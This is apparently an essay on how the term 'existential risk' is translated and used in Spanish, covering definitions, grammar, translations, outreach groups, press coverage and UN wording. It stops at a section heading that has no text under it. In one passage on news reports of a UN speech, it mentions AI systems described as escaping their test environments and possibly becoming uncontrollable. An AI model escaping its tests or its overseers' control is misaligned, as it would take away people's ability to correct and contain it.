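# "Riesgo existencial": how "existential risk" is translated into Spanish

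## What "existential risk" means and what "riesgo existencial" says

*Riesgo existencial* (plural *riesgos existenciales*) is the usual Spanish translation of *existential risk*, which means a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the English term in 2002, and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord made it better known with *The Precipice* (2020). The Spanish term is a calque, a translation that copies a foreign expression part by part using native words. Spanish already had both words, so only the pairing came from English.

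Much of the trouble with the Spanish term was already present in the English. The definition depends heavily on the idea of lost potential, which neither *existential* nor *existencial* suggests.

### The English definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if the people affected can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if the risk would annihilate them or cripple them irreversibly. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, so a terminal risk need not be deadly. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines it as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

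The second half of that definition covers scenarios in which people survive. Bostrom described a world government, perhaps a fundamentalist religious or ecological one, that permanently stops technological progress and has surveillance good enough to put down any revolt. He compared the result to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He also described a repressive global regime that has very advanced technology but allows only a small part of the good it could bring. The damage must be permanent, so a high death toll alone does not make an event an existential risk. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover.

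A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) slightly changed the definition to refer to "premature extinction" and to potential for "desirable future development". He also renamed the cases without extinction: permanent stagnation, flawed realization (humanity gets the technology but uses it in a hopelessly flawed way) and subsequent ruination. He noted that most discussion until then had dealt only with extinction.

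Ord's definition, which the research group Convergence Analysis quotes in a guide to the vocabulary, is shorter. An existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. The wording no longer mentions extinction, which is now one of several ways to destroy that potential. Ord also counts nearly complete destruction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation with a remote chance of recovery. He even counts a permanent freeze at today's level, if humanity could have gone much further. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may be catastrophic for the child in the long term.

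English writers often use the term more narrowly than either philosopher. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reported that in the literature it more often meant extinction, and cited a research centre with the term in its name, whose website spoke of a threat to "the existence of our entire species". *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable for its purposes, since it covers only scenarios that bear on extinction. Bostrom's definitions nonetheless remain the most popular, according to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). An English reader who takes the term to mean "something that could kill us all" is therefore following a common usage, but misses half of the definition.

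### Bostrom's definition in Spanish

The philosopher Peter Singer (2024) quoted the 2002 definition in an opinion article for Project Syndicate. Data Noticias, a Spanish-language site, carries a Spanish text of the article with a link to the original. The text has no translator credit, and the note on the author includes a half-translated book title ("The Budista and the Ethicist"), so it may well be machine output. It is therefore a reasonable sample of how word-for-word translation renders the definition, but weaker evidence of what a careful translator would choose.

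| English | Spanish | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an adverse outcome | un resultado adverso | Same meaning, word for word |
| would either annihilate | aniquilaría | Keeps the conditional; drops "either", which the later "o" ("or") makes unnecessary |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | la vida inteligente originada en la Tierra | Unpacks the compound; still not limited to *Homo sapiens* |
| permanently and drastically | de manera permanente y drástica | Two adverbs become "in a permanent and drastic manner" |
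| curtail | reduciría | Somewhat weaker: "would reduce" |
| its potential | su potencial | Same meaning, equally vague |

Only "curtail" loses any meaning in translation. To curtail something is to cut it short, while *reducir* can describe a small decrease, so the Spanish definition conveys severity only through its adverbs. A few lines later, Singer imagines runaway warming that leaves most of the Earth too hot for people. This "reduciría el potencial" of intelligent life, perhaps for millennia, but the planet would cool in time and the survivors' descendants would spread out again. He concludes that a disaster of this kind is not an existential risk because the loss is temporary, even though the verb is the same as in the definition. A Spanish summary that left out *de manera permanente* would therefore not convey the concept.

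The Spanish word *potencial* is no vaguer than the English "potential". Torres objected that no fact determines what humanity's "potential" is; a transhumanist might take it to mean ever-growing technological power, and an anarcho-primitivist might take it to mean a return to hunting and gathering. A translator cannot remove this vagueness and probably should not try to.

A Spanish reader who sees the whole sentence learns nearly everything an English reader does, but most readers will see only the words "riesgo existencial", which convey much less.

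### How the Spanish term is built

*Existencial* is the adjective corresponding to the noun *existencia*. In *El tratamiento de los adjetivos de relación en el diccionario*, Jiménez Ríos (1999) points out that *-al* is the most productive Spanish suffix for forming relational adjectives, such as *residencial* from *residencia*. *"existencial" meaning in Spanish*, a page of data from Wiktionary, traces the word to Latin *existentialis*, and Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *existential* gives the same late Latin source for the English word. Spanish did not borrow the adjective from English, but their shared origin makes the calque look natural. The translator only has to replace "risk" with *riesgo*, put the adjective after the noun, as is usual in Spanish, and make it agree in the plural, as in *riesgos existenciales*.

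Grammarians call an adjective like this relational. It means only "related to X", and the reader infers the relation from the noun and the context. *Crítica musical* is criticism about music, while *sonido musical* is a sound that is itself musical. The grammarian Ignacio Bosque, whom Jiménez Ríos follows here, holds that such an adjective's meaning is not intrinsic but depends on its relation to the noun.

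This explains why *existencial* seems to mean different things in two everyday Spanish phrases. SpanishDict's entry for *existencial* gives the example of an artist whose *crisis existencial* in the early nineties turned his painting in a new direction. The crisis concerns the meaning of his life, not his survival. SpanishDict's entry for the English word *existential* translates a sentence about climate change using the phrase "una amenaza inmediata y existencial" for island nations, meaning a threat to their survival. *Existencial* means "related to existence" in both phrases, but readers understand it differently because a person lives through a crisis, which makes them think of that person's life from the inside, while a threat could end whatever it is aimed at.

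*Riesgo* works more like *amenaza* than like *crisis*, so Spanish speakers should easily read *riesgo existencial* as a risk to survival. According to Jiménez Ríos, many relational adjectives can be replaced by *de* plus the noun, but that fails here because *riesgo de existencia* would mean a risk of existing. A speaker has to say *riesgo para la existencia* ("risk to existence"), which still doesn't specify whose existence is at risk and could refer to a company's. Neither phrase mentions humanity, permanence or potential.

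A dictionary is unlikely to help much. Jiménez Ríos went through the entries in the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, the standard authority on Spanish vocabulary, and found that it most often defines relational adjectives with the formula "perteneciente o relativo a" ("belonging or relating to"). Applied to *existencial*, the formula gives "belonging or relating to existence". Bosque complains that such definitions are enough to recognise an adjective but not to use it properly. Jiménez Ríos would like dictionaries to list the nouns that each adjective usually goes with, and for *existencial* a short list including *crisis* and *amenaza* would be more useful than the formula.

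English dictionaries show the same range of meanings. Merriam-Webster's entry for *existential* lists "an existential crisis" and "the existential threat of climate change" under a single sense, "of, relating to, or affirming existence". This fits the idea that the two phrases differ because of their nouns, not because the adjective has a second meaning. A separate sense, "existentialist", covers uses such as "an existential novel". The entries in Oxford Learner's Dictionaries and Dictionary.com also separate the sense related to existence from the one related to existentialism, the philosophical tradition concerned with individual human existence, freedom, mortality and meaning. The adjective may cause confusion in Spanish, but translators did not create its two senses.

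The calque has also given rise to related terms. Pérez (2021), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a Spanish summary of the 2008 book of that name for the National Autonomous University of Mexico, uses *catástrofe existencial* for the event itself. She also uses *desastres existenciales*, as does the Spanish text of Singer's article. The English text, printed in the Oman Observer as *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024), has "existential disasters". Separate words for the risk and the event are useful. Convergence Analysis complains that English authors mix them up, and cites a paper on pandemics that gives the chance of one "causing an existential risk". The intended word was presumably "catastrophe", because practically any pandemic carries some risk, however tiny.

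### Three terms and three cases

Spanish has two other terms close in meaning to *riesgo existencial*. *Riesgo de extinción* ("extinction risk") names the feared event directly. *Riesgo catastrófico global* ("global catastrophic risk"), which some Spanish-speaking organisations prefer, is the broadest of the three. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book, used the English term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale.

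They did offer rough thresholds, which Pérez reports in Spanish. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars is too small to be a global catastrophe, while one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars is big enough. They left the range in between open. Pérez writes the larger sum as "10 billones", because a Spanish *billón* is a million million. A reader who mistranslates that as "10 billion" gets the figure that the editors gave as too small.

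The table tests the risk of each of three events against each term.

| Event | Riesgo existencial | Riesgo de extinción | Riesgo catastrófico global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent world tyranny that nobody escapes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pandemic that kills 10% of people, followed by full recovery | No | No | Yes |

The first row assumes that nothing takes our place. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without a catastrophe if people slowly evolved into another intelligent species.

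The tyranny shows the difference between *existencial* and *extinción*. *Existential risk*, a wiki entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues that also gives the English short form "x-risk", lists "permanent global totalitarianism" alongside extinction as an example. The tyranny's place in the last column is a little less obvious, since a stable tyranny might kill relatively few people and the thresholds measure only deaths and dollars. But Pérez includes world tyrannies ("tiranías mundiales") in her list of global catastrophic dangers and describes existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks.

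In a world of about eight billion people, the pandemic would kill some 800 million, eighty times the threshold for a global catastrophe. It would be far worse than anything in living memory, but it would not be an existential risk, because humanity would recover.

*Riesgo de extinción* is clearer than *riesgo existencial*, but it excludes the tyranny and every other future in which people survive with their prospects ruined. It is the better term when a writer means only extinction, and Convergence Analysis recommends the plainer term for that use. The substitution misleads when the writer carries over a claim about the wider category. The Data Noticias text of Singer's article does this with Ord's best-known number, giving one in six as the probability that our species will die out ("se extinga") within 100 years. Ord's estimates are of existential catastrophe, which also includes unrecoverable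 collapse and permanent dystopia. A Spanish reader has no way to notice that the text applies his number to a narrower event.

*Riesgo catastrófico global* loses the idea of permanence. It covers the pandemic and past disasters such as the Black Death and both world wars, which Pérez lists as global catastrophes that have already happened. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows why some people object to this. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the second wipes out all of later history. *Riesgo catastrófico global* hides this difference because it covers both wars. If the survivors of the first war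 eventually rebuild, *riesgo existencial* covers only the second.

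## The term in Spanish translations of Bostrom and Ord and in effective altruism outreach

Bostrom's papers on transhumanism are easier to find in Spanish than his papers on existential risk. His website lists Spanish translations of four papers: "Transhumanist Values", "A History of Transhumanist Thought", "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" and "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". It lists only Russian and Belarusian translations of the 2002 paper that defined *existential risk*, and no translations of the 2013 revision.

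The list of translations on Bostrom's website is incomplete. It has no translation of "Astronomical Waste", his essay on what humanity loses by developing technology late, although altruismoeficaz.net has a Spanish version with a recording by the Argentine voice actor Martin Wullich. A Spanish text of the 2002 paper may also exist, but Bostrom's site does not list one.

### The books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that outthink people, has a commercial Spanish edition, *Superinteligencia*, which Teell published in paperback on 4 October 2016. A catalogue of Central American university libraries lists a "third edition" dated 2014, the year of the English original. The cataloguer also spelled the publisher "Tell" and placed it in Oxford, so the subtitle given there, *camino, peligros, estrategias*, may contain another error (the English has the plural "Paths"). Neither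 this record nor the one for the 2016 paperback names the translator.

Neither the title nor the opening of the blurb contains the term, in Spanish or English. The blurb opens by comparing us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, which implies that our species might be in danger too.

Ord's *The Precipice*, which has "existential risk" in its subtitle, has had less success with publishers. On 6 June 2023, a user called davidfriva posted an unofficial Spanish translation on the EA Forum as a shared Google Drive file. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (*altruismo eficaz* in Spanish), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It lists the post under *Effective altruism in Spanish*, with 14 points and one comment.

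No commercial Spanish edition of Ord's *The Precipice* seems to have followed. The bookshop Pasajes offers the book as an English paperback, and Casa del Libro's Latin American site labels it "libro en inglés". Neither listing is conclusive, since a shop could list a Spanish edition separately.

Pablo Melchor, president of the Spanish charity Ayuda Efectiva, has been close to several attempts to get such books translated. Melchor (2025) writes in *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"* that publishers are "quite uninterested" because only a handful of English-speaking intellectuals are famous enough to guarantee sales. His two examples are the Spanish translations of *The Scout Mindset* and of *What We Owe The Future*, William MacAskill's book on our obligations to distant generations, which had nine and six Amazon reviews respectively across all countries. Reviews are only a rough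 measure of sales, but a widely read book would surely have more than nine.

The English originals don't fill the gap. Melchor describes language as "friction" rather than a barrier, because most of the people who would be interested know some English but feel that reading a whole book in it is too much effort. He adds that people in Spain usually hear about new work from local explainers, not from the people doing it. His publisher argued that a Spanish author with a following would outsell an international one whom few Spaniards have heard of. His book, *Altruismo racional*, is about poverty and effective giving, and he deliberately left out AI safety and the long-term future, so it will probably do little to spread the term *riesgo existencial*, however well it sells.

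### Ord's definition in the hands of Spanish writers

If Melchor is right about local explainers, their wording matters more than any translated book's. Two of these explainers worked directly from Ord's English. Jon Rueda wrote *La adolescencia de la humanidad* (2022), an essay on Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless teenager, which the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) hosts on its website. López de Pomar (2021) reviewed *The Precipice* for *Persona*, the psychology journal of the University of Lima. Pérez's summary for the Mexican university is a useful comparison, although she worked from Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book rather than Ord's.

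| Writer | Spanish wording | In English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rueda | "amenazan con destruir el potencial a largo plazo de la humanidad" | threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential |
| López de Pomar | extinction and "otras formas de permanente destrucción del potencial humano" | extinction and other forms of permanent destruction of human potential |
| Pérez | extinction, or to "disminuir la calidad de vida de forma drástica y permanente" | extinction, or to reduce the quality of life drastically and permanently |

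Rueda's first sentence is almost exactly Ord's definition. His next sentence says that such events can extinguish the species or drastically limit its potential "(incluso de manera irreversible)", meaning "even irreversibly". The word *incluso* implies that permanence only makes the event worse, whereas Bostrom and Ord both require it. On Rueda's explanation, a terrible century followed by full recovery could count as an existential catastrophe.

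The essay also focuses heavily on extinction. Rueda opens by saying that we will die out some day, and argues that we should avoid doing so too early. The examples range from supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts to self-replicating nanobots, but don't include permanent tyranny. A reader could easily conclude that *riesgo existencial* is a scholarly name for *riesgo de extinción*, even though the definition near the start is broader.

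López de Pomar keeps the idea of permanence and gives an example other than extinction, the inability to recover from a social collapse. The weakness in his wording is *potencial humano*. *Humano* is another relational adjective, so the phrase can mean the potential of the species or of a person. Melchor uses the English phrase "human potential" in the individual sense when he writes of the potential lost to child mortality. Readers of a psychology journal are perhaps especially likely to think of individuals, and *el potencial de la humanidad* would have prevented that misreading with only two more short words.

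López de Pomar makes it clear whose existence is at stake. He introduces Ord's subject as risks that threaten the survival of human beings, and his last sentence is about "la existencia misma de la especie" ("the very existence of the species"). When he discusses the danger of an AI whose goals differ from ours, he puts the English "value alignment problem" in brackets after his Spanish. He doesn't do this for *riesgo existencial*, presumably because he thought readers would understand it.

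Pérez's version omits "potential", which makes it easier to picture but changes which futures it covers. It excludes Ord's scenario in which humanity stays permanently at today's level, because nobody's quality of life would fall.

Rueda also gives Ord's book a Spanish title, *El precipicio: Riesgo existencial y el futuro de la humanidad*, but a reader looking for a Spanish edition would find only the English one. He cites the English edition and marks both of his quotations from it "traducción propia" ("my own translation").

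### Tlön and altruismoeficaz.net

The largest body of translated writing on the subject is online and free. Stafforini, who is from Buenos Aires, directs Tlön, an organisation that translates material on "effective altruism, existential risk, and global priorities research" into several languages. In March 2025 Tlön officially launched altruismoeficaz.net, a Spanish-language library of over 650,000 translated words on these topics. It contains the movement's introductory handbook, dozens of other well-known articles, short biographies of the authors and hundreds of mostly brief encyclopedia entries.

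The site Altruismo Eficaz, which shares its name with its podcast, presents itself in Spanish as a collection of readings on "altruismo eficaz, riesgo existencial e investigación sobre prioridades globales". These phrases translate Stafforini's three English ones in the same order, so *riesgo existencial* is evidently Tlön's standard translation. The term is singular and names a field of study, as "existential risk" often does in English, and it appears without an explanation.

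The tags are meant to provide the explanation. Each article has one or more tags, and each tag is an encyclopedia entry. A reader who doesn't know a term can follow the tag to a short definition, and from there to other articles on the same topic. Tlön borrowed the design from English-language forums but thinks it is particularly useful for translations, because an idea may have no other introduction in Spanish. English-speaking newcomers who find an entry unclear can look the term up elsewhere.

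This makes a few lines of text very important. The Spanish entries are translations from the EA Forum's wiki, where the entry by Bloom and colleagues defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of the long-term potential of life". It also mentions permanent failures short of extinction. A faithful Spanish translation would supply most of what *riesgo existencial* leaves out, including the permanence missing from Rueda's explanation.

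The site also helps a little in that it can show the abstract of a cited work in Spanish, even if nobody has translated the work itself, and its citations point automatically to a Spanish version when there is one. Every page has an audio version, mostly in synthetic voices. The narration includes notes that add substance, such as a translator's explanation of a term, and skips those that only give a reference, such as a citation of Bostrom.

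Tlön does not seem to have published a glossary or a reason for choosing *riesgo existencial*. This is not very surprising, since translators usually defend a choice when it has a serious rival, and Spanish already had both words. The site does not require the term either. The description of one episode, on philanthropy, expresses the idea behind the definition in ordinary words, as making it more likely "que la humanidad alcance su potencial" ("that humanity reaches its potential").

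Grants pay for this work, so it doesn't depend on the sales that worry Melchor's publishers. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had recommended about $1.5 million for translating material on effective altruism, existential risk and related topics. The money covered many languages, and the grants to individual translators covered thirteen, including Spanish. Open Philanthropy also funded altruismoeficaz.net. When the site launched, Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to publish the most important new ones in Spanish within a week of the English. At that pace, Tlön's usage is likely to become the default for anyone who reads about these subjects in Spanish, even if a future publisher of Ord prefers a different term.

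### Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and its name

The organisation that took the subject to Spanish-speaking governments has the broader term in its name. Jaime Sevilla and three colleagues launched the website Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks") in September 2021. They hoped it would attract people searching for information in Spanish and planned to promote it among civil servants who manage risks for the Spanish government. Melchor advised them, and his charity paid for the site's upkeep. The project hired a team in early 2023 and later became the ORCG, the *observatorio* that hosts Rueda's essay.

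Its public explanations fit the name. In *Concurso de ensayos sobre Riesgos Catastróficos Globales en Español* (2022), Sevilla announced an essay competition with prizes of up to €1,000. He told entrants that the stability of society depends on our skill at preventing and coping with events that could affect the world on a large scale, and listed pandemics, climate change, nuclear risk, asteroids, volcanoes and advanced AI. The verb translated here as "coping with" is *sobrellevar*, to bear or get through something, which people can do with a pandemic or a bad volcanic winter but not with an existential catastrophe.

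The 2023 team defined global catastrophic risks much as Bostrom and Ćirković had, and chose three priorities: food supplies after a nuclear war or another disaster that blocks sunlight, epidemic detection, and AI regulation in Spain. With only three months of funding, it started with food. It later contributed a chapter on extreme food catastrophes to work on Argentina's national plan for reducing disaster risk.

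Neither the founders nor the later team appears to have explained the name. They may have chosen the broader term because it suits the work. An official planning how to feed Argentina through a nuclear winter does not need to decide whether humanity would eventually recover, a question that *riesgo existencial* would raise.

There is even less reason to think that the founders wanted to avoid existentialist philosophy. They knew the English term well, as Sevilla was then affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The organisation also published Rueda's essay, whose subtitle begins with "Riesgos existenciales". The essay was probably an entry in Sevilla's competition, since it has a word count at the top and Rueda last checked one of his sources on 24 May 2022, six days before the deadline. Rueda uses both terms, introducing an essay about existential risks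 as a guide to the debate on "riesgos catastróficos globales".

### AI safety groups

Spanish-language groups concerned with AI became more visible in 2025 and 2026, and their public titles tend to name the field, AI safety, rather than the danger. The EA Forum list includes a pilot survey in Yucatán (May 2025), a newsletter in Spanish (January 2026), a beginners' guide labelled "[Español]" (March 2026) and the first in-person meeting of a Spanish-speaking community called IAS (Madrid, April 2026). All four titles use the English words "AI safety", and none includes *riesgo existencial*. Because the forum is mostly English-speaking, these titles are weak evidence of which terms the organisers use among themselves.

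Spanish prose on the same danger is often just as plain. Sevilla's competition used the phrase "riesgos asociados a la inteligencia artificial avanzada" ("risks associated with advanced artificial intelligence"). Altruismo Eficaz describes its own subject as *riesgo existencial*, but it introduces an episode on technical safety research by presenting that research as a way to make "una catástrofe relacionada con la IA" ("an AI-related catastrophe") less likely. The phrase is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how bad the catastrophe would be or whether anyone could recover from it.

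## The term in the Spanish-language press and in official documents

Newspapers were using *riesgo existencial* years before Tlön or the ORCG existed. The Argentine newspaper La Nación used it in a report on Bostrom's institute at Oxford, probably in 2013, when his second paper on the subject came out. La Nación gave the paper's title as "Riesgo existencial como prioridad global". The English title is *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, so the Spanish leaves out "prevention" and makes the risk itself the priority. La Nación may not have introduced the error, because the article quotes interviews with the BBC and is probably a translation.

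The term appears only once more, near the end, where Bostrom complains that people haven't yet grasped its importance. The rest of the article is about extinction. It opens with the question of whether we are on the brink of "nuestra propia inesperada extinción" ("our own unexpected extinction") and then sorts dangers by whether anyone would survive. It excludes nuclear war because enough people could survive for the species to continue, which is the right test for *riesgo de extinción* but not for *riesgo existencial*.

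*La humanidad en el abismo*, an essay in the Telefónica foundation's magazine *Telos*, dates from soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. It criticises Bostrom, Ord and "longtermism", the view that the very long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The essay mostly leaves "longtermism" and "Effective Altruism" in English, although it uses *largoplacismo* once for the former. It uses the Spanish *riesgo existencial* from the first mention, a phrase that requires no newly coined word.

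Telos also explains the concept better than La Nación did. It describes a non-existential catastrophe as "potencialmente reversible" and an existential one as "determinante" ("decisive"). *Irreversible* would have been clearer, but the contrast conveys permanence. The essay also uses the adjective more loosely, calling good causes that do nothing to reduce existential risk "proyectos no existenciales". Out of context, most Spanish readers would probably take a *proyecto existencial* to be a life plan.

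### Twenty news items from September 2026

A sample of twenty Spanish-language news and opinion items about AI, published from 7 to 20 September 2026, gives some idea of present usage. Seven come from Spain, four from Argentina, three from Mexico, and one each from Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. The other two come from Euronews' Spanish service and a Latin American business site. The table sorts the items by the wording of their headlines and summaries, so an article may use other terms in its body text.

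| Wording | Items | Items about Türk's UN speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *riesgo existencial* (two also have *amenaza existencial*) | 7 | 6 |
| *amenaza existencial* only | 1 | 1 |
| *extinción* or *extinguir* | 4 | 0 |
| Plain wording only, such as "kill us all" | 8 | 0 |

The sample is not representative. It came from searches for the terms themselves, which probably makes all of them look more common than they are, and it covers only two weeks.

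The last column is more informative than the totals. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to the English transcript of Türk (2026), in *HRC63*. All seven items about the speech have *existencial* in the headline. Of the other thirteen, only Crónica Central's *Expertos alertan de que la inteligencia artificial podría suponer un riesgo existencial* (2026) does, and it comes from a Spanish site that seems to be a news aggregator. The sample is small, but journalists seem to repeat the term when a source uses it and rarely choose it themselves.

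Most of the remaining items are part of a debate that began the same week, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic. In Colombia, Semana's *¿La IA acabará con la humanidad?* (2026) quotes his warning that AI "podría matarnos a todos" ("could kill us all") before the decade ends. It also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the probability of AI killing all humans by then at more than 10%. The verb *matar* ("to kill") also appears in El Plural's *El apocalíptico mensaje de un ex investigador de OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026), Alteridad's *¿Qué sucede después de leer que la IA podría matarnos a todos?* (2026) and La Nación's *El jefe de seguridad de Anthropic dice que hay más de un* (2026).

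Coxon and Hubinger were talking about everyone dying, which *matar* conveys exactly. The technical term, *riesgo existencial*, would have widened their claim to include futures in which people survive, so these headlines don't show that newspapers dislike the term.

The meaning of plain wording can shift, though, even within one article. A day after La Nación reported Hubinger's figure, it published *¿Existe más de un 10% de probabilidad de que una IA termine* (Lanzi, 2026). The headline applies the 10% to an AI that ends humanity, but the description of the main picture applies it to an AI that "genere una catástrofe" ("causes a catastrophe"). The figure still holds as a minimum, since killing everyone is one kind of catastrophe, but a reader would picture something much milder.

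Other plain phrases are even vaguer. El Mostrador's *Por qué preocupa que la IA pueda amenazar a la humanidad* (2026) uses only the verb *amenazar* ("threaten"), which can refer to harm of any severity. It appears to be the same story as BBC Mundo's *Por qué hay preocupaciones de que la IA pueda amenazar a la*, so the sample counts the two as one. Muro (2026), in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?*, writes of "la destrucción de la humanidad" and argues that such warnings also advertise the companies' products. Alvy (2026), in *Va a ser el fin del mundo por culpa de la IA*, refers to the end of the world and jokes about it.

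Of the four items with extinction words, only Corvín's *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial acabar con nosotros?* (2026) uses the set term, in the phrase "riesgo de extinción por IA". Bustos (2026) uses the verb in its quoted headline, *La IA podría extinguirnos antes de 2030*. Diario Sabemos' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial destruir a la humanidad?* (2026) refers to "la extinción humana", and Barros's *Anuncian el apocalipsis por culpa de la Inteligencia Artificial* refers to a prediction that AI "extinguirá la vida humana". The headlines of these last two use the looser words *destruir* and *apocalipsis*.

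### One speech in three Spanish versions

Türk's speech allows a closer comparison because several Spanish versions of the same English sentences exist. The Venezuelan newspaper Primicia ran one from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle as *La ONU alerta que la IA es un "riesgo existencial"* (Diaz, 2026). Another appears in *ONU advierte que la IA podría representar un riesgo existencial* (Luices, 2026), on the Mexican site SDPnoticias. A third, from the Spanish news agency EFE, appears in *IA podría representar un riesgo 'existencial' para la humanidad* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026), also in Mexico.

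| English | Diaz | Luices | Aristegui Noticias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| industry insiders | expertos de la propia industria | expertos del sector | expertos de la industria |
| could pose | pueda suponer | podría suponer | posible |
| existential risk | riesgo existencial | riesgo existencial | riesgo existencial |
| cast iron guarantees | garantías férreas | garantías sólidas | garantías de seguridad |

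The three translations all use *riesgo existencial*, but they differ in nearly everything else. They do all turn "insiders" into experts, which makes them sound a little more authoritative. One translates "cast iron" as iron, another as solid, and the third omits it. "Alignment", the problem of making an AI's goals match ours, has no settled translation. Semana uses both *alineamiento* and *alineación* in a single paragraph.

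The press also specifies whose existence is at risk. All eight items that use the adjective include "para la humanidad" or "para nuestra especie", six of them in the headline.

The Deutsche Welle and EFE texts warn that AI could become uncontrollable and describe systems that escaped their test environments. *La ONU alertó que la inteligencia artificial avanzada representa una amenaza existencial* (Vega Lavado, 2026), a report for the Peruvian channel Canal N, does the same. None of the three explains *riesgo existencial* or mentions that people might die, let alone that humanity might survive with its prospects ruined. Türk hadn't defined the term either, so a reporter who wanted to explain it would have needed another source.

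Some outlets treat the term as a quotation and others as ordinary vocabulary. Primicia's headline puts quotation marks around *riesgo existencial*, while Aristegui Noticias puts them around *existencial* alone. EFE's text quotes the whole phrase, so Aristegui's marks probably attribute the word to Türk, but they could also suggest that the adjective is odd or exaggerated. Luices and Vega Lavado use the term in their own sentences without quotation marks, and SDPnoticias lists it among the article's keywords.

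Three headlines about AI as an existential risk omit Türk's "could". Primicia's uses "es" ("is"), Tribuna's *ONU advierte que la IA representa un riesgo existencial para la humanidad* (2026) uses "representa" ("represents"), and Euronews' *Jefe de derechos humanos de la ONU advierte que la IA plantea* (2026) uses "plantea" ("poses"). The omission makes Türk sound surer than he was, though it matters less than it would with *catástrofe existencial*, since a risk is already only a possibility.

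### When the risk becomes a threat

Reporters often replace *riesgo existencial* with *amenaza existencial* ("existential threat"). The Deutsche Welle text quotes Türk using *riesgo*, but its own first sentence uses *amenaza*. Canal N's page has *riesgo* in the headline and *amenaza* in the title for social media. Tribuna uses a third variant, *peligro existencial* ("existential danger"), in a photo caption.

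Inversor Latam's *La IA podría convertirse en una amenaza existencial para nuestra especie* (2026) goes further and puts that whole title in quotation marks, although the English transcript of the speech contains neither "existential threat" nor "species". Prothom Alo's English-language *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* also changes "risk" to "threat", with "existential threat to humanity" in quotation marks in its first sentence. Spanish reporters may therefore have copied the change from an English report.

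Replacing *riesgo existencial* with *amenaza existencial* does little harm in an article about humanity as a whole. *Amenaza* usually names the source of the danger and *riesgo* the possibility of harm, so "AI is a threat" and "AI poses a risk" mean much the same thing. The problem is that Spanish speakers can also use *amenaza existencial* when the existence of something other than humanity is in danger. A low-cost rival may be an *amenaza existencial* for an airline, and an invasion may be one for a small country.

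If the airline goes bankrupt, its passengers can use other airlines, and a country that loses its independence may regain it. *Existencial* therefore doesn't imply global scope in either case, or permanence in the second. A reader who knows the adjective from such uses will reasonably take *riesgo existencial para la humanidad* to mean only extinction. Frequent loose use may also make the phrase sound like a strong way of saying "very serious".

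### The United Nations and a defence university

The UN has used both "riesgos existenciales" ("existential risks") and "amenazas existenciales" ("existential threats") in Spanish texts about the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments that world leaders adopted in September 2024. The second paragraph of the Spanish draft resolution, United Nations' *El Pacto para el Futuro*, states that the world faces "crecientes riesgos catastróficos y existenciales" ("growing catastrophic and existential risks"), many of them the result of our own decisions. On the day the pact was adopted, the UN's Spanish news service posted that it would help institutions deal with "las amenazas existenciales que afronta la humanidad" ("the existential threats facing humanity"), a post reproduced in OnCuba News' *Líderes mundiales adoptan el Pacto para el Futuro en la ONU*.

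The draft's wording could refer to two groups of risks, some catastrophic and some existential, or to risks that are both. Spanish grammar allows either reading because both adjectives are plural and follow a plural noun. Readers can therefore easily miss the distinction between a disaster from which humanity recovers and one from which it doesn't, even though the phrase includes a word for each. The sentence defines neither word, and a diplomat could agree to it without having a view on which risks belong in which category.

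Spanish texts sometimes omit the term. Argentina's defence university published a Spanish notice, titled *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, of a report by the American research institute RAND. The report covers AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The notice's English text refers repeatedly to "global catastrophic and existential risks", but the Spanish summary above it describes risks that could damage or even "acabar con la civilización humana" ("put an end to human civilisation").

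That phrase is easier to understand than *riesgo existencial*, but it means something different, since a civilisation could end and later recover. The Spanish title also uses "global" to describe the study instead of the size of the disaster. It means a global assessment of catastrophic risks, while the English text describes an assessment of global catastrophic risk.

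## Confusion with existentialism, in Spanish and in French

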